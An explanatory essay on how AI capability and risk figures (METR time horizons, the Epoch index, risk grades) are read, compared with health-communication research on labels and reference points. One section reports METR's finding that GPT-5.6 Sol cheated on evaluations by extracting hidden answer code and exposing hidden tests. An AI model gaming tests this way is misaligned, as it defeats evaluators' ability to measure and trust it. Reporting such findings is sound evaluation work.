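The best-known research on this problem concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does define its probability terms. In its reports, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10% and "very likely" means one above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers varied widely from person to person and often differed from the official meanings, even among people who could consult the definitions.

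Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work with 25 samples from 24 countries in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). People generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the IPCC's when the sentence included the numerical range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

If the same tendency applies to AI, some readers will take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than Anthropic has in mind. These studies didn't test AI developers' risk grades, though, and "low risk" is vaguer than "unlikely" because it can refer to the size of the harm as well as its probability. People also have different standards for what counts as low. Few passengers would call a 1% chance of a plane crash low, although they might describe a 1% chance of rain that way.

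OpenAI's grades are on a different scale from Anthropic's "low" because they describe a model's abilities. When OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, it means that the model, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's "low" is a judgement about the risk of catastrophe after taking protections into account, so one model could deserve both labels.

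Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic's risk judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that alignment risk is still low. Even so, Anthropic could give a probability range as wide as its uncertainty without suggesting precision it doesn't have. If it wrote "low (less than 5%)", or whatever range it has in mind, readers could see how unsure it is and whether the next "low" means the same thing.

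## Task time and capability points: scores on scales of their own

A grade such as "low" has no unit, and a percentage is a share of one test's questions or attacks. Two research groups have tried to put AI models on scales that outlast any single test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, whose points have no meaning outside it.

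### A curve through timed tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's *time horizon* measure. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as each task's length. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

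Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped *logistic curve* to this decline:

chance of success = σ(β × (log horizon − log task length)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit gives two numbers, the horizon and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference between their logs is zero, so the chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve is at 80%.

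On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so:

β = log 4 / log(289 / 27) ≈ 0.58

chance on an eight-hour task = 1 / (1 + (480 / 289)^0.58) ≈ 43%

| Time the task takes a person | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
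|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The curve is much less certain than the precise figure of 4 hours 49 minutes suggests. METR's 95% confidence interval for that 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The curve's steepness is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the gap was almost elevenfold. With the same 50% horizon and a fivefold gap, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes instead of 27, while the chance of success on an eight-hour task would have dropped only from 43% to 39%.

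### Why it doesn't mean five hours of work

When people say that Opus 4.5 "can work for five hours", the five hours refer to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model runs. Someone who hears the claim will probably imagine an assistant that runs by itself for an afternoon and then gets stuck. The question-and-answer section of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for days without achieving anything, which would not raise its time horizon.

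The model fails some one-minute tasks and completes some that take a person all day, so 4 hours 49 minutes is not a cutoff between tasks it can and can't do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* imprecisely describes the result as the length of "the longest task that the model can complete", though it correctly sets out the logistic method a few lines later.

The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a second attempt after a failure will often fail too, as with repeated attacks.

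Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that 50% success is a very low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right that the bar is low. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure isn't trustworthy, and METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on a few broken ones. But the curve does show that a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on short tasks.

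His objection is weaker against the trend. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204 days, so the stricter threshold gives lower numbers that grow at nearly the same rate.

The claim is also limited by the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those set in a changing environment. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could split them up.

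According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used METR's chart to claim that human-level AI is near, and people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The chart measures neither human-level AI nor the risk of catastrophe. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR complaining that people read too much into it.

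### Whose hours they are

METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they were new to the particular task, had no colleagues to ask, and did not know the code's history. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

Kwa and colleagues gave a few real repair jobs from METR's own software to both contractors and the people who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would have predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor 4 hours 49 minutes would take the person who knows the code best 16 to 58 minutes. A company deciding whether a model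 could replace that person should use the shorter times, but the conversion is only a rough guide because the experiment was small.

Few of the longest tasks have measured human times. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lack a valid measured time.

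Even the measured times can understate a task's difficulty, because METR averages only the successful attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks in the original paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimates that allowing for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of about 2.3.

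The doubling time barely moved in any version of that analysis, and the formula explains why. If all of METR's task times were half what they should be, correcting them would double every model's horizon but leave each predicted chance of success and the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would distort the trend as well as the level. METR could have introduced such an error by putting stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

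Changing the tasks changes the measured trend. METR's January update replaced some tasks, corrected others and added more long ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The ratio between the two rose from 26 to 61, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR also switched to a different harness, but that accounted for only a small part of the difference.

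Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether multiplying a time horizon by the same factor always means the same amount of progress. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship, and found that difficulty for models barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did, which is a good reason to believe them. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

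### 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours

A horizon also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another it added code to its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

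| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first treatment credits the model only with tasks it solved honestly. This probably understates its skill, since it might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. The last treatment measures its ability to satisfy the scoring program by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data could rule out very little.

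METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained the cheating clearly, but also converted the largest figure from hours into nearly seven full-time work weeks, which makes it easier to picture but no more reliable.

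The problem began before Sol. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. To find the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate was twice the previous leader's, and Lee couldn't tell whether the jump was real or a statistical accident. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

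METR has since broadened its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a cut-down version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

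Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on coding tasks would not have predicted either result. Human completion times are also harder to get for longer tasks, because timing one person on a 200-hour task takes five working weeks, and the person may still fail.

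### The Epoch index: capability minus difficulty

An index doesn't need timed people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, such as an old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard ones. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula to them:

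score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets two, its difficulty and its slope. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Benchmarks are linked through the models they share. If many models take both an easy test and a medium one, and others take both the medium test and a hard one, their scores place all three tests on the same scale.

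This formula has the same form as METR's, with capability in place of log horizon and difficulty in place of log task length. METR bases task length on how long people take, so its numbers are in units of time. Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from the AI models' own scores, so nothing outside the data sets the scale.

They estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4's at 1.60. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 2. The formula predicts these scores:

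GPT-5: σ(2 × (2.65 − 2.15)) = σ(1) ≈ 73%

GPT-4: σ(2 × (1.60 − 2.15)) = σ(−1.1) ≈ 25%

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would give GPT-5 102.65, GPT-4 101.60 and the benchmark 102.15. The differences would stay the same, so the predicted scores would still be 73% and 25%, and no benchmark result could show which set of numbers is correct. The zero is therefore arbitrary. The size of the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

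Epoch AI's published index sets its scale differently, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper, those models are at 1.81 (for the June 2024 version of Sonnet) and 2.65, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points, and GPT-4 comes out at roughly 125 on the index.

| Comparison | Paper's scale | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
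| GPT-5 minus GPT-4 | 1.05 units | 25 points |
| That gap, divided by the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A gap between two scores is meaningful only in comparison with another gap, and that comparison, in the last row, is the same on both scales. GPT-5 is therefore neither 66% nor 20% more capable than GPT-4, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Ho and colleagues write that it isn't clear what it means for GPT-5 to have a capability of about 2.6, and suggest measuring progress in jumps between familiar models. By that measure, o1-mini's improvement over GPT-4 was half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

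A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Two models with equal index scores could therefore perform very differently on the task a buyer has in mind. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also ignores chance levels and ceilings. They expect their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks to be too high because few models have done well on them.

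### What a rate of progress can show

The index is better suited to measuring speed. In the paper, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points on the published scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch AI's more recent estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two estimates cover different periods, and OpenAI used its own internal version of the index, so the difference is weak evidence that OpenAI is moving faster than the field.

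Dividing one rate by another removes the arbitrary unit, so the ratio would be the same if Epoch had put GPT-5 at 15 points or at 15,000. METR did this in a study of Anthropic published in November 2026, after spending more than two months examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

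The conclusion that progress has sped up depends on the scale being evenly spaced. If a point is easier to gain at 160 than at 140, a model that improves at a constant pace will appear to speed up. Nguyen and Fithian found this kind of unevenness in METR's hours, and an index has no outside measure that would reveal it. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the real speed-up could be smaller, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on which models are included. METR's figure includes unreleased ones, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

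### GPT-6 Astra at 61 and at 53

Some indexes are simple averages of benchmark results, so a model's score can change when the index's makers change the tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines results from a set of benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the index and 53 on a later one, although the model itself had not gotten worse.

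Replacing a single test can cause a drop of that size. If an index averages ten tests, and its makers replace one on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 15%, the model's average falls by 8 points. The replacement is good practice if every good model has mastered the old test, because that test no longer separates the leading models. But a reader who remembered Astra's 61 from the old version would think a rival that scored 57 on the new version was four points behind Astra, when it was actually four points ahead.

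The statistical approach of Ho and colleagues handles new tests better than an average does, because it assigns a hard benchmark a high difficulty, so the benchmark doesn't lower the score of every model that takes it. The estimates still shift a little whenever new data arrive. Readers of an average need its version number as well as the score.

### Hours or points

A reader who sees only "150 points" is like Hsee's students with the unfamiliar exam score. They can learn that one model ranks above another and that scores are rising, but almost nothing else, and the index can support little more than that. A time horizon seems much more informative because everyone knows what five hours of work is like. But readers then also imagine a competent colleague, an ordinary office job and a finished result, none of which METR measured.

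Ho and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by converting points into time. They matched their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found a close relationship, with capability accounting for 85% of the variation in log horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, between METR's old estimate of 138 minutes and its new one of 214. The conversion makes the index easier to talk about, but the converted figures have every weakness of METR's time estimates. It can also produce a horizon for a model too capable for METR's tasks to measure, and no one has checked that horizon against the time people take.

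In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

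Opus 4.5, released almost a year earlier, has a fitted chance of success between 43% and 53% on METR's tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's newest agents are unlikely to be less able than that model. More likely, an hour of work inside a company is harder for AI than an hour of METR's tidy, checkable tasks. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimated the human times and its staff may have handed over harder jobs as the agents improved. The comparison supports Naam's claim about the level more than his wider case against the charts, since OpenAI's own success rates also rose quickly.

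OpenAI also broke the results down by type of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A manager could use these figures to decide which jobs to delegate, but could not have derived them from a time horizon in hours or a score in points.

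## Hospital ratings and laboratory results: what happens when a reference point is added

Someone who looks up a blood test result online has much the same problem as a reader of an AI capability index. The page shows a creatinine result of 2.2 mg/dL, and most people can't tell whether that is fine, worrying or an emergency. Health communication researchers have been testing remedies for about twenty years. They add a label, marker or comparison to a number, show different versions to different groups, and measure how people respond.

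Their trials measure three outcomes that summaries often merge. *Understanding* a number means being able to say what it means. *Discriminating* between numbers means responding differently to different values, as Hsee's students did with the exam scores once they knew the range. *Deciding better* means making choices that serve the reader's interests, such as picking the hospital where fewer patients die. A patient might understand that a creatinine result of 2.2 is above the normal range but find it just as alarming as 3.4, and go to hospital when a routine appointment would do.

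### "Poor" and "excellent" hospitals

In *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues tested *evaluative labels*, words such as "poor" and "excellent" printed with a number to show how good it is. In one of their four experiments, people rated how attractive a hospital was after seeing its scores on three measures of performance. Some saw only numbers from 0 to 100, while others also saw labels. The labels led people to give the quality figures more weight and to rely more on the most relevant ones.

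The labels helped people who were good with numbers about as much as people who weren't. With labels, the less numerate also relied less in their ratings on their mood at the time, which had nothing to do with the hospital.

The labels apparently didn't make people think harder about the numbers. With labels, people remembered the quality figures no better and the cost figures less well. In a reaction-time test, feelings came to mind more readily than thoughts when labels were present. Peters and colleagues suggest that the labels work at least partly through emotion, so someone who sees "excellent" beside an 85 may simply feel good about the hospital.

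In *Numeracy, numeric attention, and number use in judgment and choice*, Tiede, Bjälkebring and Peters later tested labels on harder numbers, such as a washing machine's electricity use in kilowatt-hours. The 548 participants rated products on a seven-point scale. Each fact stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers time how long people looked at it.

| | Numbers only | Numbers and labels |
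|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating when the main feature went from "bad" to "excellent" | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Time spent looking at the numbers, per product | 4.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

The labels helped participants tell good products from bad ones, again regardless of their skill with numbers. But participants spent much less time on the numbers and may have been responding mainly to the words.

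There is less evidence that labels improve decisions. Tiede and colleagues describe a field study in which traffic-light labels on a menu helped less numerate people cut their calories, while plain numbers helped the highly numerate do the same. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* surveyed people using ten hospital comparison websites. They chose the hospital with the lowest death rate, adjusted for patients' risk, 72% of the time on the two sites that marked a range as "good quality" and 58% of the time on the others. The sites also differed in other ways, so the marked range may not explain the whole gap.

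### Where doctors start to worry

Most online laboratory results come with a *standard range* of normal values. A patient whose result is outside it knows that the result is unusual but not whether it matters. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) added a second marker, which they call a *harm anchor*, in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*. They placed it well outside the range and labelled it "many doctors are not concerned until here".

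In the experiment, 1,618 American adults imagined viewing their own results for ALT (a liver enzyme), creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and platelets (blood cells that help with clotting). For each test, they saw a slightly abnormal result and then an extreme one, both drawn on a line. An ALT of 80, for example, was outside the standard range but well below the marker at 160, while an ALT of 360 was far above it. The table shows how urgent each result seemed to participants, on a scale from 1 to 6.

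| Test | Slightly abnormal, range only | Slightly abnormal, with marker | Extreme, range only | Extreme, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | 4.00 | 3.08 | 5.44 | 5.32 |
| Creatinine | 4.09 | 3.52 | 4.81 | 4.71 |
| Platelets | 3.72 | 3.66 | 5.26 | 5.09 |

The marker made the slightly abnormal ALT and creatinine results seem less urgent, and had no detectable effect on the extreme ones. People distinguished better between the two levels of severity, with the gap in urgency between the two ALT results growing from 1.4 points to 2.2. If the marker had merely calmed people, it would have lowered the ratings for extreme results as well.

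The marker also changed what people said they would do. Of those who saw only the standard range, 56% said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital about the slightly high ALT, compared with 35% of those who saw the marker. The figures for creatinine were almost the same. These were intentions about imaginary results. Even with the marker, about a third of people wanted urgent care that they probably didn't need.

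The concern marker had little effect for platelet counts. The researchers think this is because even a small departure from the normal platelet range signals a real change in risk, whereas ALT can go far above its normal range before doctors worry. A concern marker is therefore most useful when a result can be far outside the normal range without being dangerous.

Another group saw coloured categories with labels such as "borderline high". On average, they rated the urgency of the slightly high ALT at 3.96, almost the same as with the range alone. The labels therefore affected perceived urgency much less than the marker did, perhaps because "borderline high" describes how unusual a result is rather than whether anyone needs to act on it.

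People liked the display with the marker about as much as the others, so a survey of preferences would not have shown its benefit. People can even prefer a worse display. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a review of such trials, mentions a study in which people preferred personalised displays that made their risk seem higher.

More reference points aren't always better. In *Improving the Understanding of Test Results by Substituting (Not Adding) Goal Ranges*, Scherer and colleagues asked 6,776 people to imagine having type 2 diabetes and receiving a blood sugar result. One result, 6.2%, was above the standard range of 4.5% to 5.7%, which many diabetics can't reach or shouldn't try to. People who saw only a goal range for diabetics, 6.5% to 7.5%, understood this result better and reacted less negatively than those who saw only the standard range. Showing both ranges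 produced no such gain, probably because people were confused that the result was above one range and below the other. Neither display changed how well people understood a result of 8.2%, which is too high on both ranges.

### "About the size of Texas"

News reports contain many numbers that few readers can judge, such as the area of a country or the cost of a budget cut. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, tested short sentences, which they call *perspectives*, that compare such a number with something more familiar. A perspective can use a ratio, a rank or a change of units. Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, give the example "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas".

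Barrio and colleagues used an online crowd to generate perspectives for numbers from news articles, then tested them in three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people. They report that the perspectives substantially improved readers' ability to recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they hadn't, and spot numbers that the researchers had altered. Riederer and colleagues later ran experiments with more than 1,000 people and found benefits that lasted six weeks.

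These results are mainly about understanding. Someone who can remember a country's area and notice a misprint understands the figure better, but that doesn't necessarily help her make a decision. Noticing errors would still be useful with AI scores. A reader who knows that virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test would have reason to doubt an article that described a score of 5.58% as twice the experts' average.

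The choice of perspective also depends on the scale. A ratio works for areas but not for Epoch AI's index, because the index's zero is arbitrary. Ranks avoid this problem but don't show how large the gaps are. A change of units suits attack success rates, because a percentage can be restated as the usual number of days between successful attacks.

### The average woman's risk

An irrelevant comparison can also influence a decision. For *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?*, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2007) asked 249 women in a hospital cafeteria to imagine that they had a 6% risk of breast cancer. A pill would cut this to 3%, but would give most women hot flashes and carry a small risk of cataracts, stroke or heart attack. Half the women read that the average woman's risk was 3%, and the other half that it was 12%.

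The women who thought their risk was above average were more willing to take the pill, with an average rating of 2.79 compared with 2.23. They were also more inclined to believe that it reduced the risk significantly (3.15 compared with 2.73), though it cut the risk from 6% to 3% in both groups. Medical Xpress' *Putting risk in perspective* (2007) reports that 62% of the women found the average helpful in deciding.

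In an earlier experiment, *IF I'M BETTER THAN YOU, THEN I'M OK*, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2004) gave 504 women the same 6% risk, but also included a group whose risk was average and a group who saw no average. Women at above-average risk were more worried and wanted the pill more than women at average or below-average risk. Those who saw no average responded much like the average and below-average groups. So the effect seems to come from the comparison alarming women who were above average, without reassuring those who were below it. That somewhat weakens the researchers' other concern, that women at below-average risk might skip their mammograms.

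Fagerlin and colleagues argue that the average risk shouldn't affect a woman's decision, because other women's risk changes neither the benefit of the pill nor its side effects. But she may find a 6% risk hard to interpret without some comparison. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* suggests that developers consider giving the average for this reason, and warns that it can backfire. The average shows how her risk compares with other women's, but not whether halving her risk is worth the side effects, and the experiments suggest that people use it to decide that anyway.

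Buyers of AI systems could easily make the same substitution by taking Claude Opus 5's lead over its rivals on prompt injection as proof that its attack success rate is low enough for them. People are less likely to check the rate itself when the comparison makes a model look good.

### A ball in a jar

Doctors often explain a small probability with an analogy. Barilli, Savadori and colleagues (2010), in *From chance to choice*, asked people to imagine drawing a winning ball from a jar. The analogy made both winning a million-euro lottery and catching malaria on a trip to Africa seem less likely. In a second experiment, about hepatitis A, only the more forceful of two versions of the analogy lowered the perceived risk.

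He and colleagues give average ratings from this research on a seven-point scale:

| Chance | Without the analogy | With the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 900 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The 1 in 100 risk is nine times the 1 in 900 risk, but people rated them only 0.4 points apart, with or without the jar analogy. The analogy lowered both ratings by a full point, so it didn't help people tell the risks apart. A researcher who had tested only the 1 in 900 risk could have reported that the analogy relieved needless worry, without discovering that it would relieve justified worry about the 1 in 100 risk just as much.

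People can be insensitive to such figures. *Overcoming number numbness in prenatal risk communication* describes a study in which 336 pregnant women judged the size of a "1 in X" chance that a baby would have some condition. Their answers depended on how severe the condition was but not on X.

Two comparison points can help with this, at least for some readers. In *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2013) had people read about a woman who learns from a screening test how likely her baby is to have a chromosomal anomaly. According to He and colleagues, the chances were 1 in 5,390, 1 in 770 or 1 in 110. People who saw only the number rated the three risks about the same, while those who also read a scenario with two other numerical risks rated them differently. But in the second experiment, this worked only for people who were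 good with numbers.

The jar may have failed because it only restates the probability, whereas comparing the probability with two other risks shows where it lies on a scale. The comparison of an AI system's accuracy with French trains had the same weakness. Analogies can still be useful, though. He and colleagues cite research by Galesic and colleagues in which familiar ones, such as "as a car alarm is to theft", helped people solve medical problems. The analogies helped people who were good with numbers on hard problems and people who weren't on easy ones.

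Comparisons can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, researchers compared the risk from radiation in food with other risks. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* reports that three comparisons most improved people's sense of understanding. Only one of them, which compared the cancer risk from radiation with the risk from smoking, improved people's actual understanding overall. Another may have worsened it for people who saw radiation as a largely unknown danger.

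### Whose cut-off?

Labels and concern markers make a number easier to judge because someone else has already judged it. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues chose the ALT marker of 160 with several clinicians and call their markers plausible approximations. They acknowledge that clinicians may reasonably disagree about where a marker belongs and that the right place depends on the patient.

A cut-off can also exaggerate a small difference. If "good" starts at 75%, hospitals with 74% and 76% get different labels, while those with 76% and 84% may get the same one. Peters and colleagues tested this with two health plans that people liked about equally when they saw only numbers. When the researchers added categories to the same numbers, more people preferred the plan that had a feature in a better category.

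Tiede and colleagues deliberately set labels against numbers in two further experiments, with 187 and 399 people. Participants chose between products using three reviewers' ratings, with 71 to 85 points labelled "good" and the band below labelled "fair". Here is an invented pair of AI models on the same scale:

| Model | Three ratings | Average | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67, 67, 67 | 67 | fair, fair, fair |
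| B | 71, 71, 53 | 65 | good, good, fair |

Model A has the better average, but model B has the better labels. In choices like this, people who were good with numbers relied more on the numbers. Less numerate people are therefore more likely to be misled by a badly placed cut-off, even though labels are partly meant to help them.

Sampling error also matters more near a cut-off. Suppose "good" starts at 60% on a test of 400 questions. A model whose true level is 61% would be labelled "fair" about a third of the time, and the label wouldn't show this uncertainty.

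Replacing a number with a label is riskier than adding a label to it. European medicine leaflets have used words such as "common" and "rare" for side effects, each with an official numerical range. According to a review, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, 120 patients on statins took "common" to mean 34.2% on average, but estimated 8.1% when they saw the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

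### Which remedy does what

The trials support different remedies for different purposes:

| Remedy | Understanding | Discrimination | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels beside numbers | No better memory for quality figures | Better, for hospitals and products | Some benefit, but cut-offs can distort choices |
| Concern marker | Not measured directly | Better on two of three tests | Fewer people intended to seek needless urgent care |
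| Goal range in place of the standard range | Better for one of two results | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| Comparison sentences | Better recall, estimates and error detection | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| The average person's risk | Most readers call it helpful | No clear evidence | Can push people towards a treatment for a poor reason |
| Analogies | Better when the analogy is familiar | None from the jar | No clear evidence |

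*Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a meta-analysis, found that giving people information about their own cancer risk made their beliefs about it more accurate. Even so, immediately after receiving the information, only about 44% judged their own risk accurately, and about 40% accurately judged how it compared with other people's.

### When nobody knows what is normal

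None of these trials used an AI score, and some of the remedies depend on conditions that AI evaluation rarely meets. A laboratory can set a standard range by testing many healthy people, and that range will probably still be useful in a few years. AI has no equivalent of a healthy population. A range based on early text-only scores on Humanity's Last Exam would have run from about 2% to 13%, far below Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4%. Any "normal" range for models would need to be dated and replaced often.

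For a reference point to help, results also have to be comparable. Two competent laboratories should get similar creatinine results from the same blood, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. With a reference point of 80%, the same model would fall below it in the first harness and above it in the second.

A concern marker also requires evidence about harm. Doctors have that evidence because they have seen what happened to earlier patients with similar results. The nearest AI equivalent is a threshold such as OpenAI's 31% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is based on experts' scores, not any record of harm at that level. Printing it beside Astra's 55.8% would probably make readers more concerned, but nobody knows whether it would make their judgement more accurate.

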